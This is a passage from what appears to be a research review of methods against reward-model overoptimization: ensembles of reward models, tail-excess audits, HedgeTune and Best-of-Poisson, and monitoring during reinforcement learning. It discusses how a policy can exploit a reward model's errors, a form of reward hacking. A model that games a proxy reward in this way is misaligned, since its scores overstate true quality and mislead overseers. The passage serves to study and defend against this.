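A further test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each grade-school math problem. Compared with using one model alone, averaging all five raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the scores overstated answer quality. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest, did not clearly improve on the average. The test had only 120 problems, and only 3% of the policy's answers were correct.

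They also tried to use labelled data to guarantee a limit on the ensemble's error. With 80 pairs of responses, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores, and they estimate a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. They review earlier experiments in which ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward model training began, although some faults still affected every member.

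### Carrying these methods over to reinforcement learning

The main obstacle is that tail excess depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For Eurus-7B on MBPP+, tail excess was +0.130 on responses from Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on responses from Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models that had negative tail excess for some policies also had positive tail excess for others. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the tail excess measured on the base policy may have the wrong sign by the middle of training.

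An auditor could instead repeat the audit on the current policy at regular intervals. The most relevant statistic for the next small step is an average, the covariance between score and true reward on that policy's own responses. Under the ideal KL-penalized policy, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to this covariance as 1/β increases, so if the covariance is positive, loosening the penalty slightly will raise expected true reward. Tail excess on the same responses would give some warning about larger steps. Real training doesn't follow the ideal path exactly, and nobody has tested this kind of monitoring against the onset of overoptimization.

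HedgeTune is connected in theory to reinforcement learning through Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of responses. Khalaf and colleagues show that if scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the ideal penalized policy with the same average score. A developer could therefore use stored responses to estimate how true reward would change with β. This estimate assumes that training uses quantiles as rewards, since raw scores are rarely uniform. It also can't include responses too rare to appear in the stored pool.

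Early stopping has no direct equivalent in training, because n\* is calculated for fixed score distributions of right and wrong answers. Best-of-Tails could carry over indirectly. Hsu and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a policy to imitate its selections, which would keep the search within responses the base policy already produces.

Ensembles and the penalty on unusual responses are the easiest to use in training because both can score any response. But the policy would optimize against the new score and could learn to exploit its remaining errors. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee still holds when each new response depends on earlier scores, provided the errors still meet the same statistical conditions. They exclude full policy training because it can violate those conditions. Their small training experiment, with three runs per method, was inconclusive.
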